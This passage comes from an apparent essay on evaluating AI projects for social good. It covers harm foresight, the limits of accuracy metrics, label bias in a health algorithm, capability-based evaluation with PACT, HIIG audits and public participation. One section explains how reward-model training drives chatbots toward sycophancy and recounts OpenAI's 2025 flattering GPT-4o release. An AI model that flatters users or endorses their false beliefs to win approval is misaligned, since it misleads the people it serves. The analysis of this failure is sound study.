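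It can, however, ask how each harm would come about. A team should be able to describe each step from the current system to somebody getting hurt. If a step requires something not yet invented, the team can record the idea and move on. The harm Grok's critics warned of required only one step, and xAI could take it at any time by removing a limit on uploaded photographs. This smaller duty answers most of Nordmann's objection because it directs attention to existing systems and people.

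It could also give teams an excuse to ignore social system harms, whose causes are often hard to separate. A university group cannot reasonably trace the effect of its language model on democracy, and regulators or public researchers are better placed to study that. But some social system harms are easier to trace. The Turkish news outlets were identifiable organisations, and one company, Alphabet, had changed the algorithms. It could measure the traffic it sent them, so it could find out how its changes had affected them without speculating about the future of journalism.

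### What forethought costs

Merton recognized the most practical objection in 1936, which is that predicting the results of an action takes time and effort, and people who tried to predict all of them would have none left for anything else. The scientists in the interview study felt this strongly, since a rival might publish first while they studied consequences. Delays can also hurt other people, such as patients waiting for a better test.

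Searching for possible harms now takes little time compared with a project that lasts months. Farsight's users had at most 25 minutes with the tool, and a RiskLens session, including interviews, took no more than two hours.

Checking the harms a search produces takes a lot of time. AHA! generated more than 800 possible harms for each planned system. If a team spent half a day investigating each one, a single system would take over 400 working days. Language models have made Merton's problem worse in one respect, because they can list possible harms much faster than anyone can investigate them.

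A team can therefore reasonably be expected to spend only a limited amount of time looking for harms, and that limit should grow with the system's power over people. An afternoon may be enough for a prototype that never leaves the laboratory, while a system that can stop someone's income may justify weeks of work. The team should first investigate severe harms that could happen in few steps, and can stop when more work no longer seems likely to change the design. It should list what it did not investigate so that whoever monitors the system knows what to watch for.

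The effort spent on foreseeing harm also has to change when the project does. The researcher whose prototype attracted a million hostile inputs had built it assuming that only colleagues would look at it. While that was true, a brief check may have been all that anyone could expect. Opening the prototype to the public was a separate decision that called for another check.

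## What accuracy and other metrics leave out

According to Premise 4, good test scores don't mean that a team has looked for harm, though the team can easily believe they do. Bondi and colleagues warned against relying on the standard metrics but did not examine in detail what those metrics leave out. An invented example makes these omissions easier to see.

### One system, four scores

A benefits agency receives 10,000 applications, of which 300 are fraudulent. Its system flags 500 applications for investigation, and 150 of those are fraudulent.

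| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fraudulent** | 150 (true positives, TP) | 150 (false negatives, FN) | 300 |
| **Honest** | 350 (false positives, FP) | 9,350 (true negatives, TN) | 9,700 |
| **Total** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The usual metrics are ratios of these numbers.

| Metric | Meaning here | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all applicants the system gets right | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 95% |
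| Precision | Share of flagged applicants who are frauds | TP / (TP + FP) | 30% |
| Recall | Share of frauds the system flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 50% |
| False positive rate | Share of honest applicants the system flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 3.6% |

The agency's system is 95% accurate, but a system that flagged nobody would be 97% accurate, because it would be right about all 9,700 honest applicants and wrong only about the 300 frauds. When fraud is rare, accuracy depends mostly on how a system treats the honest majority, so a useless system can score very well. Precision and recall are more informative. The agency can tell from precision that seven in ten of the people it investigates are honest, and from recall that half the frauds get through.

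None of the four metrics measures how an investigation affects the person investigated. The system catches 150 frauds but also causes 350 wrongful investigations. Leaving aside its running costs, it does more good than harm only if the benefit of catching one fraud outweighs the harm of 2⅓ wrongful investigations (350 ÷ 150). That may well be true if an investigation means answering one phone call. But if the agency stops payments for three months while it checks, some of the 350 will fall behind on their rent and a few may lose their homes.

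### Averages that hide a group

Suppose that 210 of the 350 wrongly flagged people belong to a group of 1,500, perhaps recent immigrants whose documents the system misreads. They commit fraud at the same 3% rate as everyone else, so 1,455 of them are honest, and the group's false positive rate is 210 ÷ 1,455, or about 14.4%. For the other applicants it is 140 ÷ 8,245, or about 1.7%. An honest person in the group is therefore more than eight times as likely to face an investigation as an honest person outside it, a difference that can't be seen from the overall rate of 3.6%.

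Bondi and colleagues give a real example of such an average. The American economy lost a net 140,000 jobs in December 2020, but women lost 156,000 and men gained 16,000. They also mention crash-test dummies, which designers modelled on the average man, leaving women 47% more likely to suffer serious injury in a crash. That is a harder problem, because there were no test results for women, so nobody could have found the danger by breaking down the results by sex.

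Where the data exist, the obvious remedy is to calculate the scores for each group, as Amsterdam did with a model for detecting welfare fraud. The agency then has to decide which scores should be equal. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova drew attention in 2017 to an equation that links them. If p is the share of a group that commits fraud, then

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall.

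Suppose the system has a precision of 30% and a recall of 50% in each of two groups, but 3% of the first group and 6% of the second commit fraud. The false positive rate is then 3.6% in the first group and 7.4% in the second. An honest person in the second group is about twice as likely to be investigated, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups. The agency could equalise the false positive rates only by letting precision or recall differ, so it has to choose which inequality to accept. The equation does not show which choice is better.

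### A good prediction of the wrong thing

A metric compares a system's output with a target, and the target may be a poor stand-in for what matters. The best-known example comes from a 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan. The study was soon used in teaching, and *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints its opening pages for data science students.

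American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so many systems use a commercial algorithm to choose patients. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a hospital where patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8, although the algorithm gave them the same score.

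The algorithm did not use race. Its makers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, reasonably assuming that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they found it harder to get care and trusted the health system less. The algorithm therefore underestimated how sick Black patients were.

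The algorithm predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A manufacturer that checked its cost predictions separately for each race would have found almost nothing wrong, so measuring accuracy by group does not protect against choosing the wrong thing to predict.

The researchers then trained three new versions on the hospital's records, changing only the target, and examined the 3% of patients each version rated most at risk.

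| Target | Share of all costs in this top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A company that compared these versions by how much future cost they captured would have chosen the first. In a separate simulation with the original algorithm, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. Black patients' share of those above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

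The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to replace cost with an index of cost and health, their measure of the bias fell by 84%. Later work, such as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, treats the case as a standard example of "label bias" ("label" is the machine-learning term for the target). The number of chronic illnesses is also a stand-in for health, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. But the researchers found that Black patients were also sicker on measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

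### Harm outside the test

A system can also do well on a suitable target and still cause harm that the test did not cover. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed children or credibly might have, and assigned each to the failure that led to it most directly.

| Main failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| How people deployed, governed or relied on the system | 779 (59%) |
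| Misuse | 297 (22%) |
| Fault in the model or other technology | 196 (15%) |
| Handling of private data | 59 (4%) |

In 2025, a weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Armed police arrived and handcuffed the student. In a test of the detector, this would count as one false positive, the same as an alarm that a guard dismissed after a glance at the screen. Jiao and colleagues consider the error ordinary and attribute the severity of the harm to the school's procedure, which did not require a person to confirm the threat before an armed response.

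Other harms build up too slowly for common tests to catch. Testers usually grade a chatbot's replies one at a time, but a child may become dependent on a companion chatbot over several weeks without any reply breaking a rule. Some victims never use the system. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, students used a commercial app to make fake nude pictures of their female classmates. A test of how the app treated its users would not have included those girls.

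The study is limited evidence for premise 4 because the researchers did not record whether any of these systems had passed a benchmark. They treat their findings about failures as provisional, since agreement between two independent coders was only 0.67 out of 1. News reports also cover sudden, shocking events more than gradual ones. Some of the 779 deployment failures would have been easy to test for. For example, Snap's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, which anyone could have discovered by registering one.

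### When the score becomes the goal

Using a score to make decisions can make the score less reliable. A team that keeps whichever version scores best, or trains a system to raise its score, rewards anything that raises the score, including behavior that scores well only because the scoring is faulty. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once governments use them for control.

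Chatbots are prone to this because developers train them partly on what people like. People compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to predict which replies they will prefer. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give replies with a high predicted rating. Since people often prefer to hear that they are right, the result can be sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a single-minded pursuit of human approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as a tendency to endorse a false belief that the user has signalled. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

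In the standard mathematical account, training changes the probability of each reply as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward).

Here β is the optimisation pressure, or how hard the developer pushes the chatbot towards high-reward replies. Suppose a chatbot asked about a bad business plan gives honest criticism 70% of the time and flattery 30% of the time, and the reward model scores flattery half a point higher. The chatbot then flatters 41% of the time with β = 1, 84% with β = 5 and 98% with β = 10, so a small bias in the ratings can become its normal behaviour. Selecting among finished replies has a similar effect. If the developer doesn't train the chatbot further but generates four replies and shows the user the one with the highest reward, the user will see flattery 76% of the time.

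*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in commercial use, reports biases in thumbs-up ratings. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery was common, and often gave none when the chatbot asked a clarifying question. After a failed experiment, the developers decided not to train directly on predicted ratings and used them only as an extra score for ranking replies.

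### How OpenAI released a flattering ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

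*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers made many versions, kept the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and gave those to small groups of users in an A/B test. The clear winner was a version that staff called HH.

| Check | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results |
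| Safety tests, mostly about malicious users | A high score |
| A/B test | Users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return each day |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

The two accounts differ on how clearly the experts warned of the problem. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to prolong conversations. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If these employees are right, the testers had identified the problem and lacked only a measurement of it.

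OpenAI says it had to decide whether "the subjective flags of the expert testers" were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It released the update because the users who had tried the model liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

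The company admitted that the launch was "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates before release. It also said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good.

The effects were presumably unintended, as OpenAI said, but they were foreseeable. A researcher had identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged the behaviour. The company says it had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Yet it launched an update that it had trained on users' approval and judged largely by users' approval, without testing for sycophancy, the most obvious risk of doing so. That fits the definition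 of neglect, although OpenAI acted quickly once users complained.

The damage the update did is harder to estimate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, but the update was in general use for only a few days, so it cannot have caused most of them. The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and OpenAI kept it partly because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding.

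The pressure to raise user numbers also returned. In August OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. Outside experts found it safer, but some users found it cold. In October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention.

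### What metrics do better than people

The release is weak evidence that companies should trust their testers' instincts over their data, because testers may well feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and nobody investigates those. A company that let any tester's doubts block a launch would also hold back useful improvements. Metrics let a company compare this month's version with last month's on the same test, and a manager who wants to launch anyway will find a bad score harder to dismiss than a colleague's feeling. A poor result on a sycophancy test might have persuaded OpenAI to hold back the update, which the testers' doubts failed to do.

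Mullainathan makes a stronger case in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), where he compares the health study with one he had published 15 years earlier with Marianne Bertrand. They had answered real job advertisements with invented résumés and found that applicants with typically White names received 50% more callbacks. The work took months of faxing and waiting by the phone, and they could not tell from the average whether any particular firm had discriminated. To study the health algorithm, he and his colleagues only had to analyse its scores for patients already on record. They soon built a prototype without the bias, but there is no easy way to correct the bias of thousands of hiring managers.

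Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan add that people who use an algorithm must specify what they want, which makes trade-offs between competing values explicit. A caseworker who dislikes immigrants may never admit it, even privately, but an auditor can calculate the 14.4% false positive rate in the benefits example from the agency's records.

Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment and had met many of the patients, yet they corrected only a small part of the health algorithm's bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that this share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health had been chosen from among them.

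This defence depends on somebody having the records and a reason to examine them. Obermeyer and colleagues could see an algorithm's inputs, predictions and results together, but companies seldom give outsiders that access. Mullainathan himself wanted a regulator with trained auditors and a requirement that companies store their data, and wrote that the United States had no such system. The researchers also had to choose to compare the scores with illness when the industry was comparing them with cost. They found the bias with a metric they had chosen because they thought a health programme should serve the sickest people.

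### Which gaps better metrics could close

Premise 4 is true of the scores that teams usually report, but not of measurement in general. Separate scores would expose how the 1,500 applicants were treated, provided the agency knew who belonged to the group and the group was large enough. In a village with 20 honest applicants, one wrongful flag changes the false positive rate by five percentage points, so the agency would do better to read the files.

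Testers can also measure a wider range of outcomes. A school could rehearse the whole response to a weapons alarm and count how often an innocent student would meet armed police. A chatbot company could test conversations that last for weeks, using simulated users who grow more dependent or deluded. After release, the benefits agency could find out how many of the 350 people fell behind on their rent. All of these numbers would help a team look for harm, but somebody must first think of the harm, and people who have been investigated may think of harms that the engineers would not.

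Optimisation pressure is harder to deal with, because any new metric can become the next target. If OpenAI trained its models to do well on a sycophancy test, they might learn to avoid the kinds of flattery it covers and flatter people in other ways. A company can reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of training, replacing them often and letting outsiders run them. It also needs people who can stop a launch over concerns that no metric yet measures, as OpenAI has promised. These people should record their reasons and predictions so the company can later check how often they were right.

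Better measurement would not settle how to weigh the results. If the agency learned that its system catches 150 frauds and causes 12 evictions, it would still have to decide whether that was acceptable. Economists could put a price on an eviction, but they would have to choose whose valuation to use, since a taxpayer and an evicted family might give very different figures. Bondi and colleagues would ask what the system leaves people able to do and be. By that standard, savings to the agency could not simply cancel out the loss of a home.

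Sometimes people object to the project itself. In an essay that Stoyanovich and Wood also reprint, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus argue that a more accurate model for predictive policing would not address many of the ethical concerns about criminal justice. People who object to heavy policing of their neighbourhood may not dispute the model's predictions of where officers will make arrests. Even a perfectly accurate model would not resolve their complaint, which is about what the police do there.

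## Judging a project by what people are able to do and be

If test scores can't show whether a project did good, evaluators could instead add up its benefits and subtract its costs. Bondi and colleagues argue that such a sum neglects minorities, though they see why it appeals to computer scientists, who are used to maximising a single quantity. They compare it to a model trained on data with one very large class, which tends to do well on that class and badly on the others. Requiring only that a project leave society better off on balance has the same fault. Their alternative comes from the capabilities approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum.

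### From resources to capabilities

In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) asked what people who believe in equality should equalise. He tested several answers on the case of a man with a physical disability. A utilitarian gives money to whoever will get the most happiness from it, so if the man gets less happiness than others from each extra pound, he receives less money, on top of his disability. Someone who wants to equalise total happiness will help him only if he is unhappy, but he may be cheerful by temperament or have learned to expect little. John Rawls's theory compares people's "primary goods", such as rights and income. The man has as many of these as everyone else, so he gets nothing extra.

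Sen thought the man still had a claim to help, because he could not move about as other people could. Sen called the ability to move about a "basic capability". His other examples were the ability to meet one's nutritional needs, to have clothing and shelter, and to take part in community life.

In the approach's later vocabulary, a functioning is something a person does or is, such as working or being healthy. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* illustrates the difference with a person who is fasting and a person who is starving. Both go without food, but the one who is fasting could eat.

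Equal resources can leave people with unequal capabilities. Suppose two neighbours do the same job for $1,500 a month. One travels to work with a $60 monthly bus pass. The other uses a wheelchair, and the buses have no ramps, so she pays $15 each way for an adapted taxi. Over 20 working days that costs $600, leaving her with $900 a month and her neighbour with $1,440. Another $540 a month would close the gap, and so would ramps on the buses. Neither would help her keep the job if her employer decided that wheelchair users could not do it.

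Bondi and colleagues divide the conditions for a capability into personal characteristics, external resources, and the wider material and social environment. AI can affect all three. For example, a system that answers a blind person's questions about a photograph is an external resource, and predictive policing changes the environment of a whole neighbourhood.

Some functionings also make others easier to achieve. In *Disadvantage* (2007), Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit call these "fertile functionings". Someone who learns to read, for example, can find work more easily, make friends and deal with officials. Wolff and de-Shalit call the reverse a "corrosive disadvantage". An honest benefit claimant whose payments stop may lose her home, and then lose her job because she has nowhere to live. Evaluators with little time should look at these two kinds of effect first, since they are likely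 to lead to others.

### PACT's questions and predictive policing

Under PACT, a team and the community choose at the outset which capabilities to pursue. Once the system exists, evaluators ask:

- How does it affect the capabilities of every group of stakeholders, particularly the capabilities chosen at the start?
- Does it damage other capabilities or functionings that people value?
- Do any such trade-offs fit the values and priorities of the people affected?

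Bondi and colleagues worded their questions to discourage yes-or-no answers because they feared a checklist would become a superficial seal of approval. They suggest that evaluators look for evidence in existing data, user feedback and the records of local non-profits. Their examples include Latanya Sweeney's finding that searches for names common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements about arrest records. Such advertisements could make it harder for an applicant to get a job.

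Bondi and colleagues also discuss predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime is likely and police patrol those places more. Residents may gain freedom if there are fewer armed robberies. But if police already treat some groups more harshly, extra patrols may reduce those groups' freedom and make freedom less equally distributed.

Suppose the patrols in one district prevent 40 robberies a year but lead to 3,000 extra searches of innocent people, nearly all of them among the district's 1,000 young men. An economist puts the harm of a robbery at $20,000 and of a search at $100. The benefit is $800,000 and the cost $300,000, so the programme has a net benefit of $500,000. The result would be the same if the police spread the searches evenly over the whole district.

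An evaluator using PACT would look at each group separately.

| Group | What they can do more easily | What they can do less easily |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeepers | Stay open after dark | Little change |
| Older residents | Go out in the evening | Little change |
| Young men | Go out with less fear of robbery | Cross the district without expecting a search |

The evaluator would then ask about further damage. Some young men might stop visiting friends or using the park. A few might lose jobs after arrests for minor offences, which would be a corrosive disadvantage. Finally, the evaluator would ask the residents, including the young men, whether they accepted this exchange.

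If the young men reject the programme, it could fail under PACT despite its $500,000 surplus. Bondi and colleagues say that a project does not deserve to be called "for social good" if it brings local gains by reducing other community members' ability to choose the lives they value. But the young men might accept the patrols because they too can be robbed, perhaps on condition that officers record a reason for every search. Conversely, a reading aid for a few blind residents might do well under PACT even if it costs more than the benefit an economist attributes to it.

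Studies of real programmes have found different gains and losses. George Mohler and colleagues reported in 2015 that patrols guided by their software in Los Angeles reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. A 2018 follow-up found no significant change in the racial make-up of arrests. In Chicago, police used a list of 426 people whom a model rated most likely to be involved in gun violence. A 2016 RAND study found that people on the list were no less likely to become victims than similar people, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. A PACT evaluation of either programme would also need to find out what residents felt able to do, which crime and arrest figures do not measure.

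### Measuring an opportunity

Measuring what people could do is harder than measuring what they do. A young man who never goes to the park may be afraid of being searched, or he may not like parks. Bondi and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and do not recommend a particular method, but they cite work by Paul Anand and colleagues as grounds for optimism.

In *The Development of Capability Indicators* (2009), Anand and colleagues used Nussbaum's list of capabilities to build a survey with more than 60 indicators, and gave it to about 1,000 British adults. They asked, for instance, whether people's health limited their daily activities and how safe they felt walking alone near home. They found that capabilities in many areas of life were linked to how satisfied people were with their lives. They also took account of personality, because a cheerful person may answer every question more positively.

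Evaluators could ask similar questions in the policed district before and after the programme begins, and in a comparable district without it. They could ask residents whether they avoid any places and, if so, whether it is because of crime, the police or something else. The answers are still self-reports, and a link with life satisfaction does not prove that a question measures opportunity.

The best-known statistic inspired by the approach is the United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI), first published in 1990. It combines three scores between 0 and 1:

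HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3).

The Human Development Index (HDI) combines a health score based on life expectancy, an education score based on years of schooling, and an income score based on national income per person. A country that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an HDI of 0.62, although the ordinary average of its scores is 0.7. Because the formula multiplies the scores, success in two areas does not fully make up for failure in the third.

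The HDI keeps Sen's idea that income alone is a poor guide to how people are doing. It loses most of the distinction between achievement and opportunity, because it records how long people live and study but not what choices they have. It omits political freedom and safety from violence, and a national average can hide a deprived group. The UN has published a version adjusted for inequality since 2010, but neither version would help to judge the policing programme, because the young men could lose much of their freedom of movement without changing any of the three scores.

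Combining capabilities also requires weights. An evaluator can call a project an improvement without choosing weights if it leaves nobody less capable in any respect and somebody more capable in at least one. But the policing programme increases safety and reduces freedom of movement, so its evaluator has to decide how much each matters. Sen acknowledged in 1979 that this was a serious problem, and thought the weights would depend on the society concerned.

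### Who draws up the list?

Nussbaum proposes ten central capabilities and argues that governments should guarantee everyone a minimum level of each. They are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), she argued that a theory of justice has to specify which capabilities matter most. She thought Sen's general praise of freedom was not enough, because some freedoms are trivial and others, such as the freedom to pollute, are harmful.

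Sen has never endorsed such a list. In his 2005 article *Human Rights and Capabilities*, he accepts lists made for particular purposes but objects to a single fixed list that theorists choose without public discussion. Nussbaum replies that her list is general and open to revision, so each society can work out the details.

Bondi and colleagues follow Sen in leaving the choice of capabilities to the community. A team could then learn about a capability its members had not considered. However, a meeting dominated by shopkeepers might discuss only safety, whereas an evaluator with Nussbaum's list would also ask about bodily integrity and political control. A sensible compromise is to let residents speak first and then use the list to ask about anything they have not mentioned.

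### When people expect little

People who have lived with deprivation for a long time may stop wanting what they think they cannot have, which philosophers call "adaptive preferences". The New York Review of Books' *Amartya Sen*, a review of one of his later books, discusses how poverty, custom or tyranny can limit what people are able to value. Sen has often cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, although widows were a particularly deprived group.

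Bondi and colleagues cite this problem as a reason not to judge projects by how well they satisfy people's preferences, since people might want different things in better circumstances. But it is also a problem for PACT, because the community chooses the capabilities and judges the result. For example, young men whom the police have searched since childhood may say that three more searches a year make no difference to them.

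Evaluators can reduce the problem by asking residents about particular events as well as their general satisfaction. They can also count searches and ask which places residents avoid, much as a doctor could have examined the widows. Residents may judge their situation differently after hearing how police behave elsewhere.

Serene Khader discusses the opposite danger in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). Outsiders can too easily assume that poor people who disagree with them do not know their own interests. An evaluator who suspects that residents have lowered their hopes should therefore show them evidence of what they lack and ask again. If they still accept the programme, their acceptance should carry more weight than before.

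### Groups and power

Some critics object that the approach focuses on individuals and neglects groups, institutions and social structures. In *Development as Empowerment* (2003), the economist Marianne Hill argued that it needed a better account of how institutional power creates and preserves unequal opportunities. That gap would be a serious weakness in a standard meant to help disadvantaged people gain power.

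Bondi and colleagues reply that a capability is itself a kind of power, because it concerns what someone is really able to do or be. These powers depend heavily on group membership, relations between groups, and institutions, so an evaluator has to examine all three. They add that expanding the capabilities of the most vulnerable people is an intermediate step towards shifting power.

The reply shows that the approach can account for how power affects people, but it does not explain who holds power or how they got it. If a considerate police chief limits searches, young men can cross the district freely, but the next chief may remove the limit. Residents' freedom is more secure if they can suspend the programme themselves. An evaluator who asked only where people could walk this year would miss this difference. Nussbaum's list partly covers it, because control over one's environment includes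 political participation. PACT covers it better when the community can end a project, as Bondi and colleagues recommend.

### Assessments in 2025 and 2026

Several organisations have recently tried to assess the wider effects of AI projects, though mostly without using the language of capabilities. IRCAI (2025), an international AI research centre in Slovenia, describes a method that the German development agency GIZ built on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and tested on seven AI activities in six countries. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has given government agencies until 15 December 2026 to start impact assessments for the AI uses its policy covers.

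The most detailed recent method for evaluating projects that claim to do good is an audit published in January 2026. Züger, State and Winter developed it at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, with Greenpeace and the organisation Economy for the Common Good, and describe the process in *Impact Matters!* They judge projects by public interest and sustainability, but do not certify that a project serves the public interest, because they think a society has to work out what that is through fair and open debate. The audit is meant to provide some evidence for that debate.

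The auditors first study a project's documents and talk to independent experts in its field. They then hold at least four interviews, two with someone who runs the project and two with someone who runs its technology. In these interviews they ask 218 questions, including what unintended results the team has seen, which stakeholders are more vulnerable, and whether the team considered a solution without AI. Afterwards, they rate the project against 32 criteria on a five-point scale from red to green. The ratings appear side by side, so readers can see both a poor result on working conditions and a good one on transparency.

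The audit covers some people whom a PACT evaluation might miss. Bondi and colleagues focus on the community where a system operates, but Züger and colleagues also ask about energy, materials and the working conditions of people who help build AI. In Döbereiner's 2026 interview, *The image of AI as a tool is far too simple*, Züger says that many workers who train AI and moderate content are badly paid and under severe psychological stress. She also warns of rebound effects, in which a company saves resources with AI but then expands and uses as much as before. Auditors can detect these effects only after they occur.

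However, the audit depends heavily on what project teams say about themselves. The auditors interview users or other affected people only when they think it necessary and relevant. They assess harm by rating whether the team has reflected convincingly on what might go wrong and taken suitable precautions. A team could score well on this even if its project left people less able to live as they wish. To answer PACT's questions, the auditors would have to interview affected people in every audit and ask what had changed in their lives.

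When they submitted the paper, Züger and colleagues had completed two audits and planned to assess 15 projects. They found that all the criteria and most questions could stay the same, but even projects with similar aims needed some project-specific questions. In the interview with Döbereiner, Züger said that both audited projects belonged to established non-governmental organisations, one fighting disinformation and the other helping people form political opinions.

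According to HIIG's *Impact AI*, the method now has seven steps and 25 criteria, and the first three case studies concern democracy. HIIG has published its report on one of these, Full Fact AI, a system that helps journalists and fact-checkers find claims worth checking but leaves people to decide whether the claims are true. The report describes the system's strengths and possible improvements, and makes recommendations.

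HIIG's *Call for Projects*, published in October 2026, invites more organisations to apply. Because participation is voluntary, teams that expect a bad result can stay away, so the audits may make the field look better than it is. HIIG accepts only systems already in operation, which lets auditors examine real effects, but too late to influence the original design.

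## How affected people can take part in evaluation

HIIG's auditors interview affected people only when they think it necessary. If affected people know of harms that designers overlook (the first half of premise 5), the auditors may miss a lot. An example from Denver in the 1960s supports this premise. Planners in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, saw that local shopkeepers overcharged, and concluded that the residents needed lessons in shopping. The residents pointed out that the shopkeepers also gave credit and advice, and often ran the only place nearby that would cash a welfare cheque. A campaign to send customers elsewhere could have deprived residents of those services. The planners and residents agreed to create credit institutions instead.

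The story comes from Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which is mostly about programmes where officials asked residents for their views and then did as they liked.

### Being heard and having control

Arnstein ranked forms of participation by how much power they give people, on a ladder of eight rungs.

| Rungs | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation; 2. Therapy | Officials use meetings to win residents' support or correct their attitudes |
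| 3. Informing; 4. Consultation; 5. Placation | Residents hear the plans, give opinions or sit on committees, but officials decide |
| 6. Partnership; 7. Delegated power; 8. Citizen control | Residents negotiate with officials, hold most of the seats or run the programme |

At a meeting in New Haven, officials told 300 residents that by attending they were participating in planning. To prove it, they asked everyone who wanted a health clinic to raise their hand. An observer said it was like asking who favours motherhood. Elsewhere, surveys found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Arnstein thought many would have answered differently if they had known that free health insurance was an option.

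Participants can find harm without having much decision-making power. The Denver residents corrected the planners even though they were only consulted. The planners were free to ignore them, however, so an evaluator who wants to know whether participation will work needs to find out who can overrule the participants as well as what they are asked.

### Panels, online votes and diagrams

Bondi and colleagues suggest several mechanisms for PACT. One is the Diverse Voices panel, a method from the University of Washington for improving technology policies before officials adopt them. The organisers recruit "experiential experts", people who belong to or work closely with a group that policymakers usually overlook. The panel reads a draft and discusses what the draft leaves out and what mistakes its wording could cause. The organisers pass these comments to the draft's authors, who decide what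 to change. A panel takes only a few hours of each member's time, but Bondi and colleagues warn that panels are hard to assemble and that their members may disagree.

For larger groups they recommend deliberation, in which people with different views look for decisions that all of them can reasonably accept. Their example is vTaiwan, a project that has used the online platform Pol.is to advise Taiwan's government. On Pol.is, people write short statements, and others click to agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply directly, which prevents long quarrels. The software sorts people who vote alike into groups and looks for statements that every group supports. It scores a statement by taking the share of each group that agrees with it and multiplying those shares.

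A statement can be scored by multiplying together the shares of each group that agree with it. If 90% of a group of 900 people and 10% of a group of 100 agree, the statement has 82% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A statement that 65% of each group supports scores 0.42, although fewer people agree with it. In 2015 vTaiwan used Pol.is to discuss Uber, and the government drew on the points of agreement when it wrote new rules for such services, though it was not obliged to. The participants were people with the time and interest to join an online debate about transport.

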